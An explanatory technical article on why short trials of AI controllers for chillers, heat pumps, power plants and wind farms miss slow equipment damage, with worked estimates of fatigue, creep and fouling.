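# Equipment damage that short trials of AI controllers miss: fouling, fatigue, corrosion and catalyst decay

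## What a short trial measures and what it misses

An AI controller is a learned or optimising program that chooses a plant's settings, such as temperatures, flows and which machines run. It usually sits above the plant's ordinary control loops and sends them setpoints, which are target values (a water temperature, for example) for the loops to maintain. Owners install these programs to cut energy use or raise output, and they judge them by trial. The AI controller runs for some days or weeks, the baseline controller (the existing rules, control loops or human operators) runs for a comparable time, and someone compares the meter readings.

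A meter registers energy use within minutes, but most equipment damage, meaning accumulated loss of life or performance, takes months or years to develop. Metal parts that repeatedly heat and cool develop fatigue cracks. Heat exchangers foul as scale, slime and dirt build up on their surfaces. Pipes corrode, and catalysts, which speed up reactions in refineries and chemical plants, lose their activity. An AI controller can accelerate any of these processes while the meter shows an energy saving.

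### Two chiller plants in 2021

DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, ran one of the best documented trials on the cooling systems of two large sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests.

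A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. Warm water returns from the building, a chiller (in effect a very large refrigerator) moves its heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers outside release that heat by evaporation. Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps. The baseline controller was the rule-based program that normally determines which of them run and at what setpoints.

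The AI controller used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from recorded results which actions bring the most reward. Its only reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each 5-minute step. At every step the program took in 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 combinations of a dozen settings. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the readings for which the building's managers had set operating limits. The program threw out combinations likely to break a limit and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy, after adding a penalty where the networks' predictions differed. In 5% of steps it instead tried a promising combination whose results were uncertain. Its horizon, meaning how far ahead it considered consequences, was therefore 15 minutes.

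Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily so that both ran in similar weather and under similar loads. They dropped the first two hours after every handover and compared the remaining hours at similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Over three months at each site, the AI controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the baseline controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. However, savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, and the trials ran as the season turned, so savings over a full year might be lower.

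These are early trials. One of the savings charts covers 19 July to 1 November 2021, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

Luo and colleagues report energy use and how well each controller kept within its limits, but they give no count of starts and no measure of fouling. They write that chillers lose capacity and performance over "months to years" as scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion foul the heat exchangers, and that efficiency jumps back after cleaning. One operating limit stopped the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, and hand-written rules, rather than the learned model, set how many ran. The trial also left out the order in which chillers take turns, which affects how evenly they share the running hours, because its time scale of weeks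 was too different from those of the other decisions.

The two-hour rule allows up to twelve on-off cycles a day and doesn't penalize switching within that limit. If a baseline controller cycled a chiller twice a day (an illustrative figure), its replacement could cycle it six times as often without breaking the rule.

The published results don't show whether the AI controller wore the plants out faster or slower than the baseline. It may have reduced wear on some parts. For example, it often called for colder water from the cooling towers than the baseline did, which makes the towers work harder and the chillers less hard.

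### Damage as a running total

A simple model explains why three months can pass without a sign. Treat damage as a sum:

D(t) = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ

Here Δtᵢ is the length of one interval of operation and rᵢ is the damage rate under the conditions of that interval, in fractions of a life per day. A new part starts at D = 0 and fails when D reaches 1. A heat exchanger or a catalyst can be said to fail when the operator has to stop and clean, regenerate or replace it. At a constant damage rate r, the part lasts 1/r days.

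A part might last ten years under the baseline controller and five under the AI controller (all figures in this example are illustrative). A 90-day trial would then use 2.5% of its life (90/3,650) under the baseline controller and 4.9% (90/1,825) under the AI controller. If the part started the trial at D = 0.40, it would end at 0.425 under the baseline controller and 0.449 under the AI controller. In both cases it would keep running with no visible change.

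Observing more parts helps only a little. Suppose a site has forty parts, with damage spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only parts that fail during the trial will be those already so close to failure that the damage added during the trial is enough to break them. That would be about one part under the baseline controller and about two under the AI controller, and one extra breakdown is too little evidence to show that the AI controller causes more damage. If the controllers alternate daily on the same machine, its accumulated damage comes from both, so a failure can't be attributed to either one.

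The trial itself shortens the part's life by only about 90 days. The greater harm comes if the owner keeps using the AI controller because of the trial's result. At D = 0.449, the part has five and a half years of remaining useful life under the baseline controller and two and three quarters under the AI controller.

Power stations provide field evidence of this delay. Many fossil-fuelled units built for steady running now start, stop and change load often, partly to make room for wind and solar power. *Power Plant Cycling Costs* (Kumar, Besuner and colleagues, 2012), which draws on an engineering consultancy's studies of several hundred generating units, found that damage from this cycling usually takes several years to show up in failure records. A unit's early reliability reveals little about the damage building up, and the failure rate later climbs very fast.

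One of their worked examples shows how faint the early signal is. A small coal-fired unit normally makes ten hot starts a year and has a forced outage rate (roughly the share of time lost to unplanned breakdowns) of 2%. Five more hot starts raise the rate to 2.043%, which adds about four hours of outage over a year of operation, far less than the variation due to chance. The estimate is a lower bound, and they warn that individual units vary widely.

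The straight sum is a simplification. The same work shows that in hot components, fatigue from cycling interacts with creep, the slow permanent stretching of metal under load at high temperature, and the two together do more harm than either alone. How soon failures appear depends partly on the creep damage already present. Two machines with different histories can therefore have different damage rates on the same schedule, and D = 1 is better read as the middle of a range than as a date.

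### An objective with a cost left out

An AI controller's tendency to cause slow damage comes from its objective, the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise. A plant owner wants low energy bills and long-lived machines. If the objective includes only energy, a strategy that saves one kilowatt-hour and adds ten compressor starts scores better than one that does neither, however much those starts damage the compressor. An objective is misspecified if it ranks strategies differently from how a fully informed owner would.

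A controller's objective can safely leave out a quantity that its settings cannot affect, or one that improves whenever energy use falls. Equipment damage meets neither condition. The settings affect it, and although gentler running sometimes saves energy too, frequent switching or a hotter reactor can save energy or raise output while damaging the equipment.

The length of the controller's horizon also limits which damage it counts. A fouled heat exchanger makes the chiller draw more power, so an energy-only objective with a one-year horizon would count fouling to some extent. With a 15-minute horizon, it would ignore an effect six months away. A growing fatigue crack may not increase electricity use until the part breaks, so an energy-only objective would leave out the repair bill even with a longer horizon.

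A controller can look successful on cost and comfort while switching equipment on and off much more often. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) report in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* that most reinforcement-learning studies of building control reward only cost and comfort and rarely measure switching. In simulation, they trained two standard algorithms to run a house's heat pump and tested each over two 14-day periods, one of peak heating demand and one of typical demand. Under one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, running costs fell by 31% in the peak period and 38% in the typical one, and discomfort was slightly below the baseline. But compressor starts rose from 1.07 to 4.29 a day in the peak period and from 1.50 to 2.64 in the typical one.

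The objective in these runs did include a charge of 1.33 euro cents for each start, so pricing damage doesn't guarantee that a controller will avoid it. Under the same charge, the other algorithm kept the compressor on throughout and made no starts. The extra starts may also matter little. Ahmed and colleagues assume a compressor rated for about 150,000 starts, which would last 96 years at 4.29 starts a day. A fourfold rise in starts is a reason to estimate the damage rate, but the count alone is not enough to determine it.

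Baseline controllers seldom have an explicit damage term either, but their rules include some protection for equipment. A timer may hold a compressor off for some minutes after it stops, or a dead band around a temperature may keep small drifts from triggering a start. Engineers add these rules by hand, often after something has broken. An AI controller that replaces the rules loses this protection unless someone restates it as operating limits, which is hard to do completely. The chiller team ended up with 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements. Luo and colleagues remark that facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but had great difficulty listing every unacceptable one in advance.

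### Which lever does which damage

Energy-saving strategies tend to rely on a few kinds of change, each of which causes its own kind of damage. Frequent switching fatigues metal parts through repeated swings in temperature and pressure. Running equipment hotter speeds up creep. Slower water scours surfaces less, so deposits build up. Cutting back on water-treatment chemicals saves money immediately but allows scale, microbial growth and corrosion to increase.

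Heat damages catalysts in several ways, some of which an operator can reverse more fully than others. *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration* separates poisoning, in which a substance binds strongly to the active sites, from fouling, in which material settles on the surface and in the pores, and from sintering, a loss of surface area caused by heat. Carbon deposits, known as coke, are a common form of fouling. *Unlocking catalytic longevity* (Anekwe and Isa, 2025) lists oxidation and gasification among the ways to restore activity, and burning off coke is the familiar example. Sintering is mostly permanent. According to the trade publication DigitalRefining, the burn that removes coke can itself sinter the catalyst if it gets too hot.

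Catalysts also decay at very different rates. Bartholomew (2017) puts the time scale on the order of seconds in fluid catalytic cracking, a refinery process, and on the order of years in ammonia synthesis. A week's trial might cover many lifetimes of the cracking catalyst but only a small fraction of the ammonia catalyst's life.

| Control lever | Kind of damage | Typical time scale | Can cleaning or regeneration reverse it? |
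|---|---|---|---|
| More switching | Fatigue cracking, worse where creep is present | Years | No; repair or replace the part |
| Hotter running (metal) | Creep | Years | No |
| Hotter running (catalyst) | Sintering, coking | Seconds to years, depending on the process | Coke often; sintering mostly not |
| Lower flow | Fouling of heat exchangers | Months to years | Yes, largely |
| Less treatment chemical | Scale, biofilm, corrosion | Months to years | Deposits yes; lost metal no |

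The last column matters most when something goes wrong. A heat exchanger fouled during a trial runs inefficiently until the owner pays to have it cleaned, which brings D back towards zero. But if a trial cracks a pipe header or sinters a catalyst, no later change of settings will repair the damage.

### What short tests borrow

Many field trials are far shorter than the chiller tests. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers covering 206 separate tests in real buildings. The tests used reinforcement learning or model predictive control, in which a program plans ahead with a model of the building and replans at every step. Among those with a known length, 15 of 52 residential tests and 67 of 146 commercial ones lasted less than seven days, and only 20 residential and 39 commercial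 tests lasted a month or more. The longest ran for a year, which is still a small part of the life of most heating and cooling equipment.

Short tests also reported larger savings. In homes, cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones, with each test weighted by its length. This gap rests on few cases. After the reviewers excluded tests that used a simulated baseline or controlled only a small part of a building, only 13 short tests remained across homes and commercial buildings combined.

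They conjecture that this happens because short tests draw down heat stored in the building's walls, floors and furniture. In winter an advanced controller may let unoccupied rooms cool. Heat then flows from the structure into the air, so the heating runs less. When the test ends, the baseline controller has to reheat the structure as well as bring the rooms back to their usual temperature. The energy for that reheating is counted as the baseline controller's use, even though the advanced controller drew down the stored heat.

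A short trial can use up equipment life in the same way. If an AI controller wears out a compressor faster than the baseline would have, the savings calculation counts the electricity but not the extra wear. The building tests are useful here because they measured the difference between short and long trials. The uncounted resource there was stored heat, which had to be replaced soon enough for people to notice.

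A longer test reduces the daily error from stored heat but not the one from damage. Khabbazi and colleagues expect the effects of stored heat to last "no more than a handful of days", so extending the test spreads the error over more days. Suppose a controller uses 60 kilowatt-hours of heat stored in the walls (an illustrative amount) that must be replaced after the test. That inflates the apparent saving by 20 kilowatt-hours a day in a three-day test and by 2 in a thirty-day test. In the earlier example of a life cut from ten years to five, the AI controller uses up an extra 0.027% of the part's life each day, and the trial misses that same daily amount whether it lasts three days or three hundred.

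The reviewers recommend a measured baseline, control of a whole building or a large and well-insulated part of it, and at least seven days of testing, ideally a month or more. The chiller trials would meet all of these recommendations. These precautions account for weather, heat leaking between rooms and heat stored in walls, but they don't reveal a crack or a thinning pipe. Such damage may go unnoticed until an overhaul or a breakdown, when a different controller may be running the plant.

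## Estimating fatigue and creep from cycling and hotter running

Engineers can estimate how fast a controller is wearing out metal parts without waiting for an overhaul. Fatigue and creep depend mainly on stress, temperature and time, and most plants log enough readings to work out all three, at least roughly. A few weeks of data can then give a damage rate for each controller, long before cracks are visible.

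### How metal cracks and stretches

A metal part can carry a load once without harm and still break after carrying it a hundred thousand times. Under each load, thin layers inside some of the metal's crystals slide over one another, and they don't return exactly to their original positions when the load comes off. Over many cycles this roughens the surface until a crack opens, usually at a weld, a groove or the edge of a hole, where the shape concentrates stress. Each further cycle pulls the crack open and lengthens it a little.

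The growth accelerates. Engineers describe it with Paris' law:

da/dN = A(ΔK)^p

Here da/dN is the growth per cycle of a crack of length a, and ΔK measures how strongly each cycle loads the crack's tip. ΔK is proportional to the stress range and to the square root of the crack length. The constants A and p come from laboratory tests. If p is 3, a crack that has doubled in length grows 2.8 times as fast. Suppose a crack starts at 0.5 mm and breaks the part at 8 mm. With the same p, it is shorter than 2 mm for two-thirds of the cycles before the part breaks, so an inspector who finds nothing after three months has learned little about the damage rate.

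In boilers, steam pipes and turbines, much of the stress comes from uneven heating. When hot steam enters a cold, thick-walled pipe, the inner surface warms first and tries to expand. The cooler metal behind it resists, which compresses the surface. Cooling reverses the pattern and stretches it. If the surface can't expand sideways at all, the stress is

σ = EαΔT/(1 − ν)

where E is the metal's stiffness, α its expansion per degree, ΔT the temperature difference between the surface and the wall's average, and ν (Poisson's ratio) a measure of how much the metal narrows when stretched. For ordinary steel this comes to about 3.4 megapascals per degree, so a difference of 50 degrees produces about 170 megapascals.

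At a steady heating rate, ΔT is proportional to that rate and to the square of the wall's thickness. A faster start between the same two temperatures can therefore cause much higher stress. A thin tube's temperature follows the steam's closely, but a thick header (the large pipe that many tubes join) heats more slowly. According to Kumar and colleagues, common sites of damage in power plants include rotor grooves, the holes bored in headers, joints between thick and thin sections, and welds between metals that expand at different rates.

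Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, so it can occur without cycling. Small voids form between the metal's crystals and eventually join into cracks. The damage depends on stress, temperature and hours of exposure. It is negligible in a chiller but limits the life of steam pipes, furnace tubes and gas-turbine blades. A controller that avoids restarts by keeping a boiler hot overnight may reduce fatigue but add creep.

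### From a log to a list of cycles

Logged temperatures rise and fall irregularly, with small swings inside larger ones, whereas laboratory fatigue tests usually repeat one swing of fixed size. Rainflow counting converts the log into a list of complete cycles, each with its own range. ASTM International's *Standard Practices for Cycle Counting in Fatigue Analysis* covers this method and several simpler ones, and notes that the definition of a cycle varies with the method.

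One common version of rainflow counting keeps only the turning points of the log, where the signal changes direction, and checks four consecutive points at a time. If the middle two lie within the range set by the outer two, it counts the swing between them as one cycle, deletes those two points and starts again from the beginning. Otherwise it moves along by one point.

Suppose the temperature of a pipe header has these turning points over a day: 50, 300, 200, 500, 400, 550 and 50°C. The operator starts the plant, pauses the warm-up, temporarily cuts the load in the afternoon and shuts down at night.

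| Turning points remaining | Check | Cycle counted |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 300, 200, 500, 400, 550, 50 | 300 and 200 lie between 50 and 500 | One of 100 degrees |
| 50, 500, 400, 550, 50 | 500 and 400 lie between 50 and 550 | One of 100 degrees |
| 50, 550, 50 | Too few points to continue; a matching rise and fall remain | One of 500 degrees |

Simple-range counting, one of the alternatives in the standard, counts every rise or fall as half a cycle. It would count the warm-up as separate rises of 250, 300 and 150 degrees and leave out the overall rise from 50 to 550. On a fatigue curve with an exponent of 5 (explained below), it would miss 44% of the day's damage.

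The log can also miss cycles, because ten-minute averages flatten any swing that lasts a minute or two. If the two controllers alternate daily, one may start the plant and the other shut it down, and cutting the log at each handover would split that large cycle in two. It is safer to count cycles across the whole log and then assign each heating or cooling half to the controller that was running.

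Before using the count, the engineer has to convert temperature into stress. A model of the part can do this from its thickness and heating rate. If the heating rates are similar under both controllers, the engineer can use the temperature range in place of the stress range, as in the examples below.

### From cycles to damage

Laboratories load many samples at different stress ranges until they break and plot the results as a stress-life curve. Over much of its length the curve follows

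N = C × S^−m

where S is the stress range, N is the number of cycles to failure, and C and m are constants for the material and the shape of the part. A larger m makes big swings matter more. Halving the range multiplies the life by 8 if m is 3 and by 32 if m is 5. Welded joints usually have an m near 3, because welds contain small flaws from the beginning and nearly all of their life goes into crack growth. Smooth machined steel often has an m of 5 or more, and engineers commonly use about 10 for glass-fibre turbine blades.

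Miner's rule then adds up the fractions of life used:

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of cycles counted at one range and Nᵢ is the number that would break the part at that range. The sum is the running total from the previous section, with cycles in place of days. Suppose the header can survive 10,000 cycles of 500 degrees and m is 5 (illustrative values). It could then survive 5⁵ = 3,125 times as many cycles of 100 degrees, or 31,250,000. On the day in the table, the large cycle uses 1/10,000 of the header's life and the two small cycles together use 2/31,250,000, which is less than 0.1% of the day's damage.

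The same arithmetic applies to a controller that switches more often. Suppose a baseline controller puts a part through two full-range cycles a day and the AI controller puts it through twelve, the most that the chiller plants' two-hour rule allowed. Suppose also that each of the twelve covers only 60% of the full range, because the part has less time to cool between starts. If one full-range cycle does one unit of damage, the baseline does 2 units a day and the AI controller does 12 × 0.6^m. With m = 5 that is 0.93 units, less than half the baseline's damage. With m = 3 it is 2.59 units, about 30% more than the baseline.

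| Range of each of the 12 daily cycles | Damage with m = 3 | Damage with m = 5 | Damage with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full range | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 2.59 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 4.12 | 2.02 | 0.34 |

A sixfold rise in the number of cycles can therefore come with either more damage or less. A controller may also learn to lower the count without reducing damage. At 60% range, the two controllers cause equal damage when m is about 3.5. A modest error in the range matters almost as much as the value of m. At m = 5, a range of 70% instead of 60% eliminates the AI controller's advantage. Damage can also rise in one part of a machine and fall in another, since a weld and a smooth shaft can go through the same cycles with different values of m.

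Comparing two controllers requires only m and the relative ranges, because the constant C is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. Predicting a lifetime in years also requires C. If the part can survive 10,000 full-range cycles, it lasts 13.7 years under the baseline controller and either 29 years (m = 5) or 10.6 years (m = 3) under the AI controller. A 90-day trial would use 1.8% of the part's life under the baseline controller and either 0.8% (m = 5) or 2.3% (m = 3) under the AI controller.

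### Where Miner's rule fails

Miner's rule gives the same total whatever order the cycles come in, but the order affects how real parts fail. A few large swings can start a crack that later small swings extend, although the small swings alone would have done no damage. In a part that is already cracked, one large pull can slow the crack's growth for a while because it leaves the metal around the tip compressed. The rule can therefore predict failure too late or too early, and even in careful laboratory tests, samples often break well before or after the sum reaches 1.

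Many steels have a fatigue limit, a stress range below which an uncracked sample seems to last indefinitely. If the AI controller's twelve cycles fall below this limit, the power law overstates their damage. However, once larger cycles have started a crack, cycles below the limit can also do damage.

Large thermal cycles can also deform metal permanently. Kumar and colleagues describe this at grooves and holes in power-plant components, where failure can come after relatively few cycles. Once metal deforms this way, stress no longer rises in proportion to the temperature swing, so engineers use the strain range (how much the metal deforms in each cycle) and a fatigue curve based on strain.

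Creep is the most serious complication for equipment that runs hot. Because creep and fatigue damage reinforce each other, a part that has used 30% of its creep life might fail after using only 30% of its fatigue life, rather than the 70% that simply adding the two would predict (illustrative figures).

*Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators* (Kumar, 2020) updates the 2012 estimates for the organisation that coordinates the power grid in western North America. It gives the example of an older plant that used to start three to six times a year and has used 40% to 80% of its design life through creep. If its operators begin starting it 50 times a year, components may fail within two to six years, after 100 to 300 starts. At the old rate, 100 starts would have taken at least 17 years. The example is based on engineering judgement rather than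 a published set of failures.

### Hotter running

Creep tests at normal operating temperatures could last decades, so laboratories run them hotter and shorter and extrapolate. The usual tool is the Larson-Miller relation. At a fixed stress,

T(20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvin and t is the time to rupture in hours. Consider a steam pipe that lasts 200,000 hours at 813 K, or 540 °C (an illustrative part). The constant is 813 × (20 + 5.301), or about 20,570. At 873 K the same stress would break the pipe in about 3,650 hours, or five months, which is short enough to test.

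Suppose an AI controller finds that running the steam 10 degrees hotter, at 823 K, saves fuel. Dividing 20,570 by 823 gives 24.99, and subtracting 20 leaves 4.99, the base-10 logarithm of about 98,500 hours. A rise of just over 1% in absolute temperature therefore halves the pipe's life. A 90-day trial, or 2,160 hours, uses up 2.2% of the pipe's life instead of 1.1%.

The constant 20 is conventional, but the best value varies between alloys. At the higher temperature, the pipe would last about 113,000 hours with a constant of 15 and about 86,000 hours with a constant of 25. A true rise of 5 degrees cuts the life to about 140,000 hours, so a 30% loss can go unnoticed if the temperature sensor has drifted to read 5 degrees low.

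Using the average temperature also overstates a part's life when the temperature varies. Engineers instead divide the time spent at each temperature by the rupture time at that temperature and add the fractions, much as Miner's rule does for cycles. If the pipe spends half its time at 803 K and half at 823 K, its average is still 813 K, but its life falls from 200,000 hours to about 159,000 because the hotter hours add more damage than the cooler hours avoid. A trial report should therefore show how long each part spent at each temperature. If the controller also raises the pressure, the stress changes, and the engineer needs the material's rupture data at the new stress.

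### What power-station records add

The largest body of field evidence comes from the consultancy Intertek APTECH, which produced the 2012 work for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Kumar and colleagues modelled damage from each unit's hourly power output, using rainflow counting to identify cycles and combining fatigue with creep. They expressed the total in equivalent hot starts, where one equivalent hot start is the damage done by an idealised gentle restart of a unit that is still warm. The consultancy then compared each unit's modelled damage with its yearly maintenance, replacement and outage costs. As a check, it reviewed several years of repair orders and estimated how much of each repair was due to cycling.

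The number of cycles alone is a poor measure of damage, as a worked example of five coal-fired units shows. Measured in equivalent hot starts, a typical hot start did about 2 units of damage and a cold start about 4.5 to 4.8. A typical drop in load, averaging 28% to 29% of capacity, did 0.05, so one hot start did as much damage as about forty load drops. One of the plants' units recorded 2,075 load drops and 344 starts. The load drops made up 86% of these cycles but, based on the typical damage from each kind of cycle, only an estimated 8% of the damage.

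These figures also give a rough estimate of m. A hot start covered about 3.7 times the range of a load drop and did about 41 times the damage. If range were the only difference, m would be close to 3, and the AI controller in the earlier example would be worse than the baseline. But hot starts also changed load faster, and the damage figures come from a model, so this is at most a hint about coal plants.

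Power output alone is a poor guide to how damaging a start is. In the example, cold starts covered a slightly smaller range of output than hot ones but did more than twice the damage, because the metal had further to warm. Hot starts may still do more damage to specific components, according to *Understanding the Price of Flexible Operations* in EPRI Journal, which is published by the US electricity industry's research institute. One possible reason is that cool water left in a pipe can strike metal that is still hot. A trial log therefore needs to include metal temperatures, or at least how many hours each machine stood idle before a start.

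The consultancy's estimates of maintenance and replacement costs vary widely between types of plant. The table gives medians in 2011 dollars per megawatt of capacity, excluding start-up fuel. Kumar and colleagues describe all of them as lower bounds.

| Type of unit | Hot start | Cold start | One typical load swing | Multiplier on load-swing cost for faster ramping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coal | $94 | $147 | $3.34 | 2 to 8 |
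| Large coal (subcritical) | $59 | $105 | $2.45 | 1.5 to 10 |
| Combined-cycle gas | $35 | $79 | $0.64 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Large gas turbine | $32 | $103 | $1.59 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Gas turbine derived from a jet engine | $19 | $32 | $0.63 | 1 to 1.2 |

Each hot start of a 200-megawatt coal unit eventually adds at least $18,800 in repairs, and each load swing adds about $670. Starts cost far less for gas turbines derived from aircraft engines because they are designed to start often. An estimate of cost per start for one type of machine therefore doesn't apply to another.

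The last column covers ramps between 1.1 and 2 times the normal rate and rests on few measurements. Kumar and colleagues called these results preliminary, and the 2020 update softened them. Kumar found that ramping 25% faster would cause no measurable increase in cost, while doubling the rate would raise costs on steam units. A controller that changes load slightly faster than its predecessor may do no extra harm, but the effect may not stay small at higher ramp rates.

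All of these figures warrant caution. The consultancy sells such studies and keeps its damage model private, and the 2012 report states that it received no editorial review at NREL. For units that ran mostly at steady load, the analysts typically required the regression to assign between 50% and 75% of wear costs to causes unrelated to load changes. The data determined only where in that range the share fell, so the finding that cycling causes a substantial share of the cost is partly an assumption. Costs also vary greatly among units of the same type. For a warm start on a large gas turbine, the middle half of the estimates runs from $26 to $145 per megawatt. A broader estimate in Power Magazine, that 60% to 80% of all power-plant failures relate to cycling, rests on the writers' experience.

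A short trial can supply the cycles and the damage ratio between controllers, but cost estimates have to come from longer records. Kumar states that a full study needs at least eight to ten years of hourly output, cost and reliability data. Where those are missing, the consultancy compares the unit with similar ones it has already studied.

The 2020 update also projects that by 2030, as plants age and maintenance spending falls, each extra hot start on a small coal unit will add 0.0194 percentage points to that year's forced outage rate. That is more than double the 2012 estimate, but five extra starts would still add only about eight and a half hours of outage in a year.

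Rough estimates are still useful. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of how scheduling plants with the wrong start cost affected Northern States Power, a US utility. Errors of up to about 50% did little harm, but large underestimates cost the utility far more than large overestimates.

### Gas-turbine makers' factors

Gas turbine owners have a simpler tool, the maintenance factors that manufacturers publish to convert hard use into an equivalent amount of normal use. Owners can then bring inspections forward to match. According to TWI's *Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, a guide from a British engineering research organisation, peak-load operation has more than six times the effect on blade life of base-load operation. A trip (an emergency shutdown) from full load uses as much cyclic life as eight normal starts.

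The factors differ between parts of the same machine. Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor really near* reproduces a formula for rotors from one edition of GE's maintenance guide:

Maintenance factor = (base-load hours + 2 × peak-load hours + 2 × turning-gear hours) / (base-load hours + peak-load hours)

Turning-gear hours are hours when a motor slowly rotates the idle rotor. Running continuously at peak load gives the rotor a factor of 2 and the parts in the hot gas path a factor of 6.

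Suppose an AI controller runs a turbine for 2,160 hours during a trial, with 10% of those hours at peak load, and the baseline would have run none at peak load (illustrative figures). Each peak-load hour counts as 2 hours for the rotor and 6 for the hot-gas parts. Ignoring turning-gear time, the rotor accumulates 1,944 + 2 × 216 = 2,376 equivalent hours, 10% more than its actual running hours. The hot-gas parts accumulate 1,944 + 6 × 216 = 3,240, which is 50% more. Three full-load trips in the same period would add as much cyclic damage as 24 normal starts, so a trial report that lists only starts can miss most of the fatigue.

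Manufacturers use these factors to prevent failures, so the factors are probably conservative and shouldn't be read as measured average damage rates. They also change, and GE Vernova now publishes a later edition of the guide. An owner should use the manufacturer's current factors for the exact model and part.

### Fatigue loads under learned wind-farm control

Recent research on wind farms has built fatigue estimates directly into the training of AI controllers. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air behind it. Most farms point every turbine straight into the wind, which maximises each turbine's own output. In wake steering, the controller turns some turbines slightly away from the wind so that their wakes miss the turbines behind. This can increase the farm's total output, but it also changes the loads on individual turbines.

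Wind engineers often express fatigue as a damage equivalent load (DEL), which is the constant load range that would do the same damage as the varying loads a part actually experienced:

DEL = (Σ nᵢSᵢ^m / N_ref)^(1/m)

N_ref is an agreed number of cycles, and the nᵢ and Sᵢ come from a cycle count. Damage is proportional to DEL raised to the power m, so a modest increase in DEL can greatly increase damage. At m = 10, a value often used for glass-fibre blades, a DEL that stays 10% higher multiplies the damage rate by 2.6, and one that stays 30% higher multiplies it by almost 14.

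Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for three simulated turbines in a row. Each controller could turn its turbine up to 30 degrees either way and adjusted it every 10 seconds. The objective rewarded the farm's power relative to a baseline of turbines facing the wind. Three versions also subtracted a penalty whenever the highest damage-equivalent load (DEL) at the blade roots, over a sliding 10-minute window, exceeded the baseline's highest by more than a set limit of 10%, 20% or 30%. A fourth version had no load limit.

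The researchers then tested one set of controllers for each limit in a 3,000-second simulation with turbulence that was not part of their training. All four versions produced more power than the baseline. Without a limit, fatigue loads generally rose on one downstream turbine and fell on the front one, so a farm-wide average could have obscured the risk to the downstream turbine. The 20% and 30% limits reduced the increase. The version with the 10% limit exceeded that limit and produced more power than the 20% version.

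One simulation of less than an hour can't establish how often a controller would break its limit, and Åstrand and colleagues call for tests in more varied conditions. They also note that their neural network predicted the DEL from wind and turbine-angle readings averaged over 10 minutes, which may filter out rapid back-and-forth turning. A controller could therefore add cycles that don't show up in the load estimate. The researchers suggest applying rainflow counting during evaluation, which would require load signals detailed enough to contain those cycles.

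Other work in the field has used cruder substitutes for loads or left them out. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of simulated wind farms for comparing learning methods, limits how long each turbine may spend adjusting itself and penalises load on the blades. One of its two simulators doesn't calculate structural loads, so it uses a substitute penalty. In the other, the penalty is based on estimated blade bending and scaled to about the size of the power reward. This scaling keeps training balanced but doesn't tie the penalty to years of blade life. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) used model turbines in a wind tunnel instead of a simulation. Its controller optimised only power, although the paper acknowledges that running a real farm also involves structural loads and component lifetime.

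## Estimating fouling from heat transfer and pressure drop

A fouled heat exchanger transfers less heat and resists flow more. Most plants already log the temperatures, flows and pressures needed to detect this, so an engineer can estimate the deposit without opening the equipment. The same is rarely possible for a fatigue crack. In the first weeks of a trial, though, the changes from fouling are usually smaller than the measurement error.

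### How deposits form

Scale forms when dissolved minerals crystallise on a surface. Some minerals, such as calcium carbonate, dissolve less well in warm water, so they form scale on the hottest walls. Particles of silt or rust drift to the wall and stick. Bacteria form a slimy biofilm, which traps more particles. In hot oils and gases, molecules react near the wall to form polymers (long chains of molecules) or, at higher temperatures, coke.

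One plant can have several types of fouling at once. Refineries warm crude oil in a series of heat exchangers, the preheat train, before it enters a furnace. According to Wilson, Ishiyama and Polley in *Twenty years of Ebert and Panchal*, solids and mineral crystals cause most of the fouling early in the train, but chemical reactions become the main cause after the desalter, a vessel that removes salt and water.

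An AI controller can speed up fouling by running walls hotter, which accelerates the reactions that form deposits and brings scale out of solution. Slower flow drags less on the deposit and, where the wall heats the fluid, also makes the wall hotter. Longer runs between cleanings give deposits time to thicken and harden. Many plants scrub filtration membranes with air bubbles, and cutting the air saves electricity but leaves more material on the surface.

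### Computing fouling resistance

The heat-transfer coefficient, U, is the heat in watts that passes through each square metre of an exchanger per degree of difference between the two streams. Its reciprocal, 1/U, is the resistance to heat flow. A deposit adds to that resistance, and the added part is the fouling resistance:

R = 1/U(dirty) − 1/U(clean)

For an even layer, R equals the thickness divided by the deposit's thermal conductivity.

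Plants don't measure U directly. An engineer works out the heat transferred, Q, from one stream's mass flow F, specific heat c and temperature change ΔT, then divides by the exchanger's area A and the average temperature difference between the streams:

Q = F × c × ΔT

U = Q / (A × ΔT_lm)

ΔT_lm is the log-mean difference, (Δ₁ − Δ₂) / ln(Δ₁/Δ₂), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the streams at the two ends.

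Suppose a 60 m² exchanger heats 20 kg/s of water from 40 to 60 °C, while the hot stream, flowing the other way, cools from 100 to 62 °C (illustrative figures). Q is 20 × 4,180 × 20, or 1,672,000 W. The temperature differences at the two ends are 40 and 22 °C, so ΔT_lm is 30.1 °C and U is about 925 W/m²K. If U was 1,000 W/m²K when the exchanger was clean, R is about 0.00008 m²K/W.

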